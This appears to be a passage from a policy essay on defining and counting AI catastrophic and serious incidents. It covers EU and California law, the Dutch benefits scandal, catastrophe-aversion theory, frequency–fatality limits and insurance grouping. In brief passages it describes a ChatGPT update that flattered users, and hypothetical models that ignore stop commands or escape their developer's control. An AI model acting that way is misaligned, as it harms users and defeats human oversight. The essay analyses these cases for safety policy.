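The OECD therefore makes scale a condition only for disasters, and it doesn't set a number even for those. An explosion that overwhelms an island with one clinic could be a disaster, even if the same explosion in Rotterdam would not be. The paper leaves each country to decide what "serious" means, so a government could still set numerical thresholds for harms less severe than a disaster.

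System A would produce about a thousand serious incidents a year but probably no disaster, since hospital staff wouldn't notice a few extra patients. System B is a serious hazard until its event happens. The ladder covers both systems, and officials can record System A's deaths without first deciding whether they form one catastrophe.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state pays part of many parents' childcare costs in advance and recovers the money if they were not entitled to it. From 2013, the tax authority's benefits office used a self-learning model to score applications for the risk of errors and fraud, as Amnesty International (2021) describes in *Xenophobic Machines*. Officials checked the highest-scoring applications by hand, without knowing why their scores were high. For part of that time, one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

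For years, when a check found small mistakes, such as a missing signature or an unpaid share of the costs, officials demanded the whole year's benefit back, and many families owed tens of thousands of euros. A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that parents had suffered "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned the next month. The Dutch data protection regulator found that the office's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021. The regulator also found that in May 2018 the tax authority still held data on the dual nationality of about 1.4 million people, long after it should have deleted them.

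Nearly 70,000 parents have asked the state for compensation, and it has recognised roughly 40,000 of them as victims. Each recognised parent receives at least €30,000, or about €1.2 billion in total. These figures include everyone the benefits office wronged, including parents selected by human fraud investigators, so they do not measure how many people the model harmed. The harsh repayment rules also caused much of the damage, and the model helped determine which families were subject to them.

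The number of children taken into care needs caution as a measure of the harm done by the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, though many people have used it that way. Statistics Netherlands first counted 1,115 children of victims whom the authorities had removed from their homes between 2015 and 2020, and the number rose as more parents were recognized as victims. When the agency later compared these families with similar ones, it found no sign that the scandal had made child protection measures more likely. The case against the benefits office doesn't depend on that number. Being treated as a fraud suspect partly because of one's nationality, and then losing one's savings over a clerical error, is a serious wrong even if the family stays together.

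California's definition of catastrophic risk would not cover any of this. The parents did not die or suffer serious physical injury in a single incident, and the decisions affected one household at a time over several years. The sums approach the law's $1 billion threshold, but they too arose from thousands of separate decisions. The model did none of the things on California's list, since it didn't help with a weapon, carry out a cyberattack or escape anyone's control. Officials used it roughly as they had intended, and it was far too small to be a frontier model.

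Under the EU's definition, by contrast, the use of nationality would very probably be a serious incident, because it infringed rights on a large scale. *AI Act*, the European Commission's public overview of the law, gives decisions on applications for public benefits as an example of where people may find it hard to tell whether an AI system has treated them unfairly.

If the model had wrongly singled out only one mother, because she was Bulgarian, and she had lost her savings, the wrong done to her would be just as serious on the rights-based view. Under the Commission's draft guidance, however, her case might not be reportable unless her health also suffered. The guidance thus requires violations of rights to reach a certain scale before they are reportable, while the Act sets no such requirement for deaths. The Commission wants to spare officials reports that need no action, but that doesn't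 show that her case is minor.

The gap may be smaller in practice. Software applies the same rule to everyone, so one confirmed case of discrimination is often good evidence of many others. If authorities judged scale by the number of people the model had scored, rather than the number who had proved a loss, a case like the Bulgarian mother's would usually qualify.

### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harm?

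Critics such as Gebru and Bender worry that dramatic warnings about the future draw attention from people whom AI is already harming. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested a version of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in *PNAS*. They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. The researchers then measured how much they worried about different dangers.

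Participants were much more worried about immediate harms than about existential ones. Headlines about catastrophe increased concern about catastrophe but did not reduce concern about immediate harms. If attention to catastrophe drew attention away from immediate harms, concern about immediate harms should have fallen.

This is good evidence against a simple version of the distraction claim, in which people who read about extinction stop caring about discrimination. It is weaker evidence about institutions, because survey participants can rate every danger highly, while legislatures have limited time and research funders have limited money. The experiments also measured reactions to only a few headlines, and years of coverage might have a different effect. Lazar and Nelson's complaint was about research priorities and company staffing, which a survey of the public can't settle.

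The evidence about institutions is mixed. The EU postponed its main rules on discrimination in hiring, credit and benefits by sixteen months but did not postpone its rules on systemic risk from general-purpose models, as one would expect if the distraction claim were right. But the EU attributed the delay to late technical standards and unprepared national authorities, and the regulation that postponed the rules also introduced the ban on non-consensual intimate images. California's governor signed a law on companion chatbots, with protections for users at risk of suicide, two weeks after he signed SB 53.

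The European Commission was also working on both kinds of harm in November 2026. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents while consulting on a template for assessing how high-risk systems affect fundamental rights. From December 2027, certain organisations will have to complete such assessments before using those systems. The two kinds of work may still compete for staff and money, but these examples make it look doubtful that attention to catastrophic risk generally distracts from present harms. Critics would have a stronger case if they identified a particular budget or bill in which present harms lost out.

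### Would reports of single injuries swamp the authorities?

People who favour high thresholds worry that if one injury is enough for a report, officials could receive so many reports that they miss the warning of a catastrophe. The European Commission partly accepts this argument, saying that limiting reports to serious incidents has an "important filtering function".

If doctors or relatives suspected System A's advice in 1% of the 7 to 8 million deaths that would occur among its users every year anyway, they could file about 75,000 reports. At most 1,000 of these would concern deaths that the system had caused, so an investigator would have to read around 75 reports to find one real case. A warning about System B could be among the same reports.

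The EU's rules would reduce this number. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and a provider has to report only when it has established a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one. If an AI system is itself a medical device, the provider reports only rights infringements under the AI Act, because medical device law already covers deaths and injuries. For general-purpose models, developers may combine several similar incidents in one report by the deadline for the earliest, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Authorities can also deal with urgent reports first. Providers have ten days to report a death, but only two to report an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a serious incident that is also a "widespread infringement" affecting several countries.

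Regulators can run a reporting scheme that receives a very large number of reports, though their staff may not notice every important pattern. The US Food and Drug Administration receives more than two million reports a year about medical devices suspected of malfunctioning or harming patients. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the EU had made incident reporting mandatory for general-purpose AI as of July 2025. No one yet has a long record of how many reports such a rule produces.

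A high threshold could also keep deaths like System A's hidden, a drawback its supporters tend to overlook. These deaths are far too few to appear in national statistics, so individual reports may be the only way for anyone outside the company to discover them. A rule that required reports only for incidents with at least 50 deaths would reduce the number of reports, but it would exclude all thousand of System A's deaths. Grouping is the better remedy, because a developer could file one report on the same dangerous advice and add each new death to it, leaving officials with a single document to read.

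## Whether a loss is worse when it happens all at once

If every death counts the same, System A and System B are equally bad, because each has 1,000 expected deaths a year. Standard cost-benefit analysis gives the same result, because it multiplies expected deaths by a sum of money per death. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016), a review of the research, gives the US Environmental Protection Agency's figure as about $8 million, so removing either system's risk would be worth about $8 billion a year. Regulators who accept this view need no special rule for catastrophes. Catastrophe-averse people disagree and would pay more to remove System B's risk.

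Some critics think expected utility gives the wrong answers for rare disasters in general. *Catastrophical risk* (2002), an encyclopedia article on environmental dangers such as climate change, argues that expected utility underestimates rare events with irreversible consequences, which people cannot learn about by experiment. In *Catastrophe avoidance and risk aversion*, Ayres and Sandilya (1986) calculated that the most a society should give up to prevent a catastrophe, if it maximises expected utility, is proportional to the catastrophe's probability. If a society has welfare U and faces a probability p of losing all of it, its expected welfare is (1 − p)U, so it should give up at most a fraction p of U to remove the danger. At a probability of 1% a year, the limit is 1%, even though the catastrophe would destroy everything.

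Whether that limit is too low largely depends on what U includes. One percent of this year's welfare is a modest budget, but 1% of all the welfare people would enjoy over the next thousand years could exceed the value of a whole year's output. Critics who think expected utility undervalues irreversible disasters may therefore be objecting to a U that leaves out the future.

### Damage that the death count leaves out

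The US President and Vice President do not fly together. If each plane has a probability p of crashing, expected deaths are 2p whether they share a plane or not. But the probability that both die is p if they share a plane and p² if they fly separately. If p is one in a million, flying separately reduces the chance of losing both to one in a trillion. It also raises the chance that one of them dies, but the country can cope with that much better than with losing both.

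Stefánsson describes a remote village with two doctors, Ann and Bob, that would struggle to attract new ones. Losing either would be a tragedy, but losing both would be a catastrophe for the village. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein applies similar reasoning to whole societies. He compares three cases with 200 expected deaths each: a one-in-a-million chance of 200 million deaths, a 50% chance of 400 deaths, and 200 certain deaths. Sunstein would address the risk of 200 million deaths first, because losing about two-thirds of the US population would harm society far more than a million times as much as losing 200 people.

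System B's event could do similar damage. Hospitals treating its victims would have to turn away other patients, and insurers might fail. Rheinberger and Treich point out that some disasters could destroy the institutions people rely on afterwards. Courts would probably not be operating after a large asteroid strike, for example, so a company's fear of being sued would do little to prevent a disaster on that scale.

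These are good reasons to worry more about System B, but they don't show that concentration is bad in itself. Suppose overcrowded hospitals cause another 20,000 deaths whenever System B's event happens. Its toll is then 120,000, and its expected deaths are 1,200 a year. A regulator who only counts deaths will already prefer System A, and an extra penalty for concentration would count the 20,000 twice. The village example is similar, because the second doctor's death does so much harm by leaving later patients untreated. Irreversibility is also part of the size of the loss, because a society that never recovers loses more than one that recovers in ten years.

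If the same people die at the same ages in two histories, and the indirect losses are equal, it is hard to say why the history in which all the deaths fall on a single day would be worse. In some cases it is better. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who must fly and can choose among four planes, one of which is defective. Each person has a 25% chance of dying whether they fly together or separately. If they each take a different plane, one of them will certainly die and three will mourn. If they fly together, there is a 75% chance that everyone lives and a 25% chance that all four die, leaving nobody in the family to grieve. Schelling thought society should encourage them to take the same plane.

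A regulator might still want a penalty for large events to account for indirect losses that nobody can estimate well. A common formula treats an accident with k deaths as equivalent to k^γ separate deaths. If γ is 1, there is no penalty. If γ is 1.2, System B's event counts as a million separate deaths, which makes System B ten times as bad as System A. If γ is 2, System B is 100,000 times as bad. Anyone using the formula therefore has to justify the exponent quite precisely. A factor of ten would be right if each direct death in the event came with indirect losses as bad as nine more deaths, which is possible but needs evidence.

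The formula also has an awkward implication for rescuers. With γ at 2, saving one person when 100,000 others have died in the same event is worth 200,001 times as much as saving the only victim of an accident (100,001² − 100,000² = 200,001). The formula can also conflict with users' own interests. Suppose System A's risk rose from 1 to 1.01 in a million. Every user who cared only about surviving would now prefer System B, but a sufficiently catastrophe-averse regulator would still choose System A and give them all a worse chance of survival. The regulator could reply that people also care about living in a functioning society, but that is again an appeal to indirect losses.

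The psychologists Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff rejected all formulas of this type in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (1984). They argued that an accident's effect on society depends heavily on what people think it reveals about future accidents. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 killed nobody directly, yet it transformed the American nuclear industry. So the number of people who die together is a rather poor guide to the indirect losses that a penalty is supposed to represent.

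### Keeney's conflict with fairness

In *Equity and Public Risk* (1980), Keeney proved that catastrophe aversion conflicts with the wish to share risks equally. Take two options for Ann and Bob. Either Ann dies for certain, or each of them faces an independent 50% risk. Expected deaths are 1 in both cases. Write u(k) for the value a regulator gives to an outcome with k deaths, so that the certain death has the value u(1). If they share the risk, both die with probability 25%, exactly one dies with probability 50%, and neither dies with probability 25%. Someone who prefers to share it must therefore hold that

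¼u(2) + ½u(1) + ¼u(0) > u(1)

Subtracting ½u(1) from both sides and multiplying by 4 gives

u(2) + u(0) > 2u(1)

This is the same as u(0) − u(1) > u(1) − u(2), so the first death must matter more than the second. Catastrophe aversion requires the opposite, because a catastrophe-averse person prefers one certain death to a 50% chance of two. That preference means u(1) > ½u(2) + ½u(0), or u(2) + u(0) < 2u(1), so no function u can satisfy both conditions.

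The conflict matters less for large populations than the example suggests. If 1,000 named users of System A were certain to die, the yearly toll would not vary. Spreading the same expected deaths equally across a billion users gives the toll a standard deviation of about 32. That is "more catastrophic" in the technical sense, but the variation is too small to cause concern. System B's standard deviation is about 9,950, and fairness cannot justify the difference, because both systems expose every user to the same one-in-a-million risk.

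Keeney also assumed that people's risks are independent, which they rarely are in a real catastrophe. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2018), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, therefore worked out when greater equality and greater correlation between two people's risks make a situation more catastrophic. Correlation can also make a risk fairer without making it more catastrophic. If a coin toss decides whether Ann or Bob dies, each has a 50% chance of dying, which is fairer than condemning Ann, and exactly one person dies either way.

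However, a regulator whose u depends only on the number of deaths cannot prefer the coin toss to killing Ann, because one person dies either way. This seems to be the real weakness of Keeney's set-up, since fairness depends on who bears the risk, and no function of the death toll can represent that. A regulator who assessed fairness separately could favour the coin toss and still be averse to catastrophe, though the two aims would conflict whenever nobody could control how the risks were correlated.

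Shared disasters can look better to people who care about equal outcomes as well as equal chances. For each possible outcome, the economist Marc Fleurbaey's method finds the level of welfare that would be just as good if everyone had it, and then averages these levels by probability. Suppose living is worth 1 and dying 0, and the method uses square roots to give more weight to the worse off. If a coin toss decides whether Ann and Bob both live or both die, the average is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5. If exactly one of them will die, the result is (½√1 + ½√0)² = 0.25. The method therefore ranks the shared fate higher.

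In Stefánsson's village, that choice risks losing both doctors. The method offers little support for System B either, because its event kills one user in 10,000 and leaves the rest alive, which is far from a shared fate. According to Rheinberger and Treich, the most common ways of adding up welfare are neutral about concentration, and so are the main economic models of climate change. Under approaches that do take concentration into account, the value of a policy can depend on people it does not affect, which many theorists dislike.

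### Peterson's proof and how to escape it

Keeney's aversion applies to risks of any size. Another form applies only to outcomes below a catastrophe threshold and gives avoiding them priority over other aims. Peterson listed several requirements for such a decision rule and proved in 2002 that no rule can meet them all. He concluded that people should give up "rigid" catastrophe aversion. His examples include maximin (choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad) and some versions of the precautionary principle. Stefánsson notes that the proof relies on principles weaker than expected utility, so rejecting expected utility is not enough to escape the result.

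A related theorem that Peterson published in 2006 shows how such a conflict arises. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, illustrates its main premise with numbers like these:

| Outcome | +10 | +5 | −5 | −10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original option | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Modified option | 15% | 35% | 35% | 15% |

The modified option makes both the best and the worst outcomes less likely. These changes cancel out, so both options have an expected value of zero. Peterson assumes that some exact compensation of this kind always exists, which he calls the Archimedean condition. Suppose that −10 is a catastrophe and the other outcomes are not. A rule that puts avoiding catastrophe first must rank the modified option strictly higher, because it cuts the chance of catastrophe from 25% to 15%. The two options then cannot be equally good. Peterson's other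 premises are that a person can rank all options consistently and never prefers an option to one that turns out at least as well whatever happens.

Another version of the conflict needs neither of those premises. In *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, Stewart (2024) considers a rule that rejects whichever option is more likely to cause a catastrophe and permits either when the chances are equal. Suppose two medical systems each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. When no catastrophe occurs, one usually cures patients and the other usually does nothing for them. The rule permits either, although the one that cures people is plainly better. Defenders of the rule can easily fix this, and lose little, by using ordinary benefits to break ties.

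The Archimedean condition is harder to give up. Boyer-Kassem rejects it because he thinks precaution rests on the idea that catastrophic harms differ in kind from others, so no ordinary benefit can make up for them. He also argues that the theorem does not apply when people cannot list the possible outcomes. But if no benefit can compensate for a higher chance of catastrophe, people would have to give up every benefit of a technology to cut that chance from 15% to 14.9%. Stefánsson points out that we all accept slightly higher risks of death for small rewards, as when someone crosses a road to pick up a $10 bill. The comparison is imperfect because a society might be risking everyone's life rather than one person's, but few people would accept unlimited sacrifices to reduce the risk in either case.

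Defenders can soften this by ignoring de minimis risks, which they consider too small to need attention. Stefánsson objects that such risks can add up. A regulator might approve a hundred chemicals because each poses a trivial risk, even though the combined risk is not trivial. The cut-off would not affect System B, since hardly anyone would call a 1% yearly chance of 100,000 deaths trivial.

The most sensible concession is to give catastrophes extra weight but not strict priority. Someone who uses the k^γ formula with γ above 1 maximises expected utility, so Peterson's theorems do not apply to them. They can treat System B as worse than System A and still accept B if its benefits are large enough. Peterson also considers a "non-rigid" form of catastrophe aversion. His result is therefore a serious problem only for people who would give up any benefit to avoid catastrophe.

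### What people prefer when researchers ask them

In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote that the public seemed to accept many small accidents more readily than rare severe ones, even when the small ones did much more harm in total. People in surveys have mostly shown the opposite preference. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from studies of choices about other people's lives. In 13 of them people preferred the more concentrated risk or gave priority to preventing small accidents, in three they were catastrophe-averse, and three were mixed.

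Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff asked several hundred students whether they would rather reduce the frequency of accidents that kill one person or of accidents that kill 300. More than 70% chose to reduce the single-death accidents, even though making the large accidents rarer would have cut expected deaths by 10%. In 1995 Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes asked 222 people about accidents on the London Underground. Only 20% thought 25 to 30 deaths in one accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, while 67% thought the separate accidents were worse. When they had to divide a safety budget, 23% preferred to spend it preventing large accidents.

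One of the contrary results came from Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982), whose reply to Keeney was also called *Equity and Public Risk*. They asked 118 people to choose between the certain death of one unidentified person in a group of 100 and an independent 1% risk for each member, and 100 chose the certain death. When Robin Keller and Rakesh Sarin later repeated the experiment, 42 of their 53 participants chose the shared risk. Neither result is much evidence about catastrophes, because the shared risk has about a 26% chance of killing two or more people but practically no chance of killing even ten.

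Keller and Sarin also asked people to divide a scarce serum among 100 islanders. They could give everyone the same dose, leaving each with a 10% risk of death, or give it all to the 50 northerners, who would face a 5% risk while the southerners faced 15%. All but one of the 53 participants chose equal doses. Rheinberger and Treich count this as acceptance of catastrophe, because equal sharing spreads the possible death tolls more widely. But it raises the standard deviation only from 2.96 deaths to 3.00, a difference too small to notice. The participants were almost certainly thinking about fairness, as their answers about which option was fairer suggest.

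Wording can reverse people's choices between a certain loss and a gamble, which makes those choices a weak basis for policy. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a disease threatens 600 people. One programme leaves exactly 400 of them dead, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. When the description emphasised deaths, 78% chose the gamble. When it emphasised lives saved, 72% chose the certain result. When James Druckman later mentioned both deaths and lives saved, 43% chose the certain result.

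Results also depend on the kind of danger and who is asked. A 2006 study of electricity generation found catastrophe aversion towards nuclear accidents. In his own 2010 study of road accidents, Rheinberger estimated γ at 0.84, which would make System B only about a sixth as bad as System A. His participants said that planners should be accountable for many small accidents but tended to excuse a rare large one as a random event. In France, 22 senior officials were strongly catastrophe-averse, though they were responsible for local safety and may have been thinking about their jobs. Swedish researchers found that the public gave priority to preventing frequent single deaths on the roads. Among public administrators, about 40% preferred to prevent large accidents, another 40% small ones, and the rest had no preference.

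Most of these studies involve fewer than 1,000 deaths, and none could attach real consequences to the answers. Experiments with money can do this. In one, people would pay more to insure against losses that struck individuals separately than against losses that struck everyone together. This fits the survey results, but a shared financial loss is very different from many people dying at once.

Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber surveyed 2,507 people in Britain and the United States for *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019). Most did not think human extinction would be uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that killed 80% of the world's population. More did when prompted to consider the long-term consequences. People may therefore neglect irreversible losses because they concentrate on the immediate deaths, so their first answers may not reflect a considered judgement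 about catastrophe.

Public reactions after an accident can also differ from answers to a questionnaire. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, a guide to how Britain's Health and Safety Executive makes decisions, describes a 1993 canoeing accident in Lyme Bay that killed four young people. The historical risk from such activities was low, and Britain normally reserved licensing for dangers such as explosives and nuclear plants. Even so, the public supported a licensing system for adventure activities, which came into force in 1996. The public was probably reacting to the victims' youth as well as to their dying together.

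### Frequency–fatality limits

Regulators have often put their attitude to large accidents into a graph called a frequency–fatality curve, or FN-curve. For each number N, the curve gives the expected number of accidents a year that kill N or more people. The regulator draws a limit on the same graph, and a site fails if its curve is above the limit at any point. The limit usually has the form

F(N) = C/N^γ

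where C is a constant. On logarithmic axes, this is a straight line with slope −γ. If γ is 1, an accident with ten times as many deaths must be ten times rarer, so the limit is neutral about concentration. If γ is 2, it must be a hundred times rarer, which makes the limit catastrophe-averse.

HSE proposes that an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from Canvey Island in the Thames, where ministers judged the remaining danger from a cluster of industrial plants just tolerable after Parliament had discussed the risks and the operators had made improvements. The criterion is therefore based on a political decision about one place. HSE warns that it applies directly only to major industrial sites and may be wrong for burst dams or crowds in stadiums.

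Analysts often extend HSE's criterion to other death tolls with a slope of −1, which gives F(N) = 0.01/N. The traditional Dutch guideline for hazardous sites, F(N) = 0.001/N², has a slope of −2, though Dutch authorities came to treat it as a reference value rather than a strict limit. The table applies both criteria to System B, whose event has a frequency of 1 in 100 per year.

| | HSE criterion, slope −1 | Dutch guideline, slope −2 |
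|---|---|---|
| Limit for 50 or more deaths | 1 in 5,000 a year | 1 in 2.5 million a year |
| System B exceeds it by a factor of | 50 | 25,000 |
| Limit for 100,000 or more deaths | 1 in 10 million a year | 1 in 10 trillion a year |
| System B exceeds it by a factor of | 100,000 | 100 billion |

System B fails even the most lenient of these tests by a factor of 50. The Dutch guideline was not designed for events that kill 100,000 people, and its figure for them is less informative. No developer could show that a system would cause such an event only once in ten trillion years, which is about 700 times the age of the universe.

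The limits apply to single sites, while System B serves the whole world, so it might be fairer to compare System B with many sites combined. Britain has had about 1,400 major-hazard sites. If each exactly met the extended HSE limit, together they could cause an event with 100,000 deaths about once in 7,000 years. System B would still exceed that combined allowance by a factor of about 70.

System A's risk to each user is one in a million a year, the level below which HSE considers individual risks "broadly acceptable". The developer would still have to take any reasonably practicable precautions. System B poses the same risk to each user but fails the limit on large accidents, so HSE would treat the two systems very differently.

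System A passes only because HSE sets no numerical limit on the total number of scattered deaths, not because of catastrophe aversion. If a regulator extended the line with slope −1 down to single deaths, the limit would be 0.01 deaths a year, and System A's 1,000 deaths would exceed it by a factor of 100,000, just as System B does. A one-in-a-million annual risk means a thousand deaths a year among a billion users, but hardly any among the neighbours of the factories and power stations for which HSE wrote its criteria, who number thousands at most.

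Frequency–fatality limits can also favour the worse of two sites. Suppose a regulator caps the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people at 0.01/N, for every N from 1 to 1,000. One site's only possible accident would kill 50 people and has a frequency of 1 in 4,900 a year. This site narrowly fails, with about 0.01 expected deaths a year. A second site that stays just under the limit at every point passes, even though it could kill 1,000 people at once and its expected deaths are about 0.075 a year, more than seven times as many. This happens because the limit tests only the point where a site does worst. The example supports Rheinberger and Treich's complaint that such criteria lack a good theoretical basis. A regulator who wants to penalise large accidents would do better to add up the expected harm, giving extra weight to large events if necessary.

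In practice, HSE has applied its criterion less strictly than the word "intolerable" suggests. Guidance quoted in HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports*, which concerns sites covered by Britain's major-accident regulations, asks officials to consider "large numbers of people being killed in one go" when they judge whether a safety measure costs too much. HSE estimated in the late 2000s that about 50 sites exceeded the criterion, but its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* describes a policy of not forcing companies to reduce risks that are a concern only because many people could die together. Under this policy, companies should make cheap improvements voluntarily, and larger ones may have to wait until a plant reaches the end of its useful life.

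## When many harms from one system count as one

HSE's limit on accidents that kill 50 or more people works only if officials can tell which deaths belong to the same accident. That is easy after a refinery explosion. But if an AI system advises a billion people, two investigators could agree about every death and still disagree about whether to count the deaths as one accident or many.

Stefánsson's speed-limit example suggests that deaths count as one outcome if one decision caused them. He points out that if a society has special rules for catastrophic risks and defines catastrophe by a threshold, the rules might apply to the 155 extra road deaths if the society counts them as one outcome, but not if it counts them as 155 separate outcomes.

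### Four grounds for grouping

Several harms might count as one because they were part of the same event, had the same cause, came from the same decision-maker or happened in the same period. Each criterion groups System A's 1,000 yearly deaths differently.

| Ground | Outcomes in a year | Deaths in each |
|---|---|---|
| Same event | about 1,000 | usually 1 |
| Same cause, if the model has 200 equally deadly flaws | 200 | 5 |
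| Same cause, if it has one flaw | 1 | about 1,000 |
| Same decision-maker | 1 | about 1,000 |
| Same period, counted by the week | 52 | about 19 |
| Same period, counted by the month | 12 | about 83 |

If the threshold is more than 50 deaths, System A can fall on either side of it without a single death changing.

How many deaths share a cause depends on how broadly we describe the cause. "The model gives bad medical advice" covers all 1,000 deaths, while "the model confuses two drugs with similar names" might cover five. A useful test is whether one repair would have prevented every death in the group. Teaching the model to tell the two drugs apart would not help a user whose heart attack it mistook for indigestion, so that user's death has a different cause from the deaths due to the drug mix-up.

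Sharing a decision-maker is too broad a reason by itself to combine harms, because it would also combine System A's deaths with those from a fire in the developer's warehouse. Stefánsson's example uses a single decision, which is narrower, but this can make the count depend on whether someone acted or refused to act. Suppose the speed limit is already high and the government refuses to lower it, although lowering it would save 155 people. The same people die for the same reason as if the government had raised the limit, so it would be odd to count one outcome in that case and 155 in this one. Treating the refusal as a decision too would avoid this, but then almost every preventable death follows from some decision. That breadth is acceptable for someone choosing between options, who has to compare everything that would follow from each, but it is much less helpful to an investigator afterwards,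 because hundreds of decisions contributed to any given death.

Happening in the same period is hardly enough reason to count harms as one, since that rule would combine every death in the world during that period. The period is more useful as a limit on groupings made for other reasons. For System A, the most workable rule is probably to group the deaths within a stated period that one repair would have prevented.

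### Why AI failures share causes

Copies of an AI model have the same weights, the numbers that training produces, so a flaw in one copy is in all of them, whereas two doctors seldom give the same bad advice on the same day. Developers also update the copies together. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people used every week, flatter its users and encourage their impulses. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. Rival models can share flaws too, because developers train them on much of the same text and sometimes on one another's outputs.

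Even a very weak link between users can change the possible death toll. If n people each have a probability p of dying, and ρ is the correlation between any two of their deaths (0 if they are independent, 1 if the two always die together), the variance of the toll is

np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With a billion users, n − 1 is so large that even a tiny ρ matters. If System A's deaths are independent, the yearly toll has a standard deviation of about 32. Suppose instead that they all come from one flaw, which has a 50% chance of being present in any year's version and kills 2,000 people when it is. Expected deaths are still 1,000 and each user's risk is still one in a million, but the standard deviation rises to 1,000. This takes a correlation of only about one in a million, compared with about one in 10,000 for System B. A developer therefore can't assume that System A's toll will be steady just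 because its victims live far apart and never meet.

An advantage of shared causes is that one repair reaches everybody. Hospitals can spend years persuading doctors to drop a bad habit, but a developer that notices a problem in a model can correct it for all users in an afternoon, if the correction works.

### One faulty update and sixty injuries

Suppose a frontier model operates machines in homes and workshops. Its developer sends out a faulty update that makes the model ignore commands to stop, and the machines seriously injure 60 people in 60 places before the developer withdraws it. Sixty serious injuries exceed the threshold in California's SB 53, and ignoring the commands would arguably count as evading the user's control. Whether the danger of such a failure was a "catastrophic risk" then depends on whether the injuries count as a single incident.

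A developer could argue that there were 60 incidents. The law, as reproduced by AGORA, requires "a single incident involving a frontier model doing any of the following". On this reading, the incident is what the model does, so the developer's release of the update doesn't count, but each of the 60 commands the model ignored does. The developer could also point out that legislators deleted the words "scheme, or course of conduct" from the bill.

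The state could reply that the harm only has to arise from one incident, and that people ordinarily count a faulty update as one, even when it affects as many machines as the CrowdStrike update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024. The deleted words prove little, because one bad update is neither a scheme nor a course of conduct. California's courts have also been willing to group more scattered events. In *EOTT Energy v. Storebrand* (1996), an appeal court held that more than 600 thefts of diesel fuel over eleven months could be one occurrence under an insurance policy if they were part of an organised scheme. However, a court need not read a safety law in the same way as an insurance policy.

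The state's best argument is that frontier models normally run as many copies. If each copy's conduct were a separate incident, a model that escaped its developer and injured 60 people through 60 copies would not meet the definition, even though loss of control is one of the dangers the legislature named when it passed the law.

The single-incident reading therefore seems better for this case, in which the failures begin with the update and end when it is withdrawn. That reading would be weaker if the flaw went unnoticed and injured one person a week for over a year, because the flaw would then look more like a permanent feature of the product. System A's deaths fit this second pattern. The dispute affects planning more than reporting, since a loss of control that injures even one person is a critical safety incident under the same law.

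### How insurers count

Insurers have argued about grouping for much longer than AI legislators have, because a policy usually sets a deductible and a limit for each claim. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, lawyers who discuss a report from the Lloyd's insurance market, note that repeated errors by one AI tool could count as one claim or many. Suppose a firm's policy has a deductible of $100,000 and a limit of $5 million per claim, and an AI tool gives 60 of the firm's clients the same bad advice. If each client loses $50,000, the insurer pays nothing if it treats the claims separately but $2.9 million if it combines them. If each client loses $1 million, the insurer pays $54 million separately but only $5 million combined. The insurer would prefer to separate small losses and combine large ones, and its customer would prefer the opposite, so they need to agree on the rule before a loss occurs.

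English courts distinguish between events, causes and catastrophes when grouping insurance losses. In *Axa Reinsurance v Field* (1996), the House of Lords held that an event happens at a particular time and place and in a particular way, while a cause can be a continuing state of affairs. A 2024 judgment on whether insurers could combine their Covid-19 losses when claiming on their own reinsurance placed a "catastrophe" between the two. According to the law firm BCLP's summary, *English Court decides Covid-19 is a “catastrophe”* (2024), a catastrophe in these contracts need not be sudden or confined to one time and place. It must be a coherent and identifiable happening that breaks radically with what came before, and a continuing state of affairs does not qualify. The court held that the outbreak of Covid-19 in the United Kingdom was a catastrophe. The Court of Appeal later agreed, calling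 this "plainly correct", as Estates Gazette reports.

This test resembles Posner's idea of a break in the flow of events, but it doesn't require the harm to be sudden. It would probably cover a faulty update that did enough damage, but not the steady deaths caused by System A. The judge declined to give a general definition because the meaning depends on the contract, so the test is a helpful model rather than a rule for safety law.

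Such contracts often also limit a group of losses to a fixed period, usually 72, 168 or 504 hours. System A would cause about 8, 19 or 58 deaths in those periods, so the total would exceed 50 only in the longest one.

With AI, insurers worry most about one failure that produces claims from many customers at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said in November 2025 that insurers could not afford a mistake by an AI provider that turns into "1,000 or 10,000 losses", according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). Insurance normally works because most customers don't have losses at the same time. If thousands of customers rely on one model, a single defect could lead them all to claim at once. The Geneva Association, the industry's think tank, counts excessive maximum losses among the main reasons generative AI is hard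 to insure. CSIS compares the problem to terrorism and nuclear accidents, for which governments have had to support private insurers.

Many insurers have responded by preparing to exclude AI risks from their policies. Standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies took effect in January 2026, and more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions that year. State regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April. Some insurers may never use the exclusions. AIG, for example, obtained permission but said it had no current plans to apply them.

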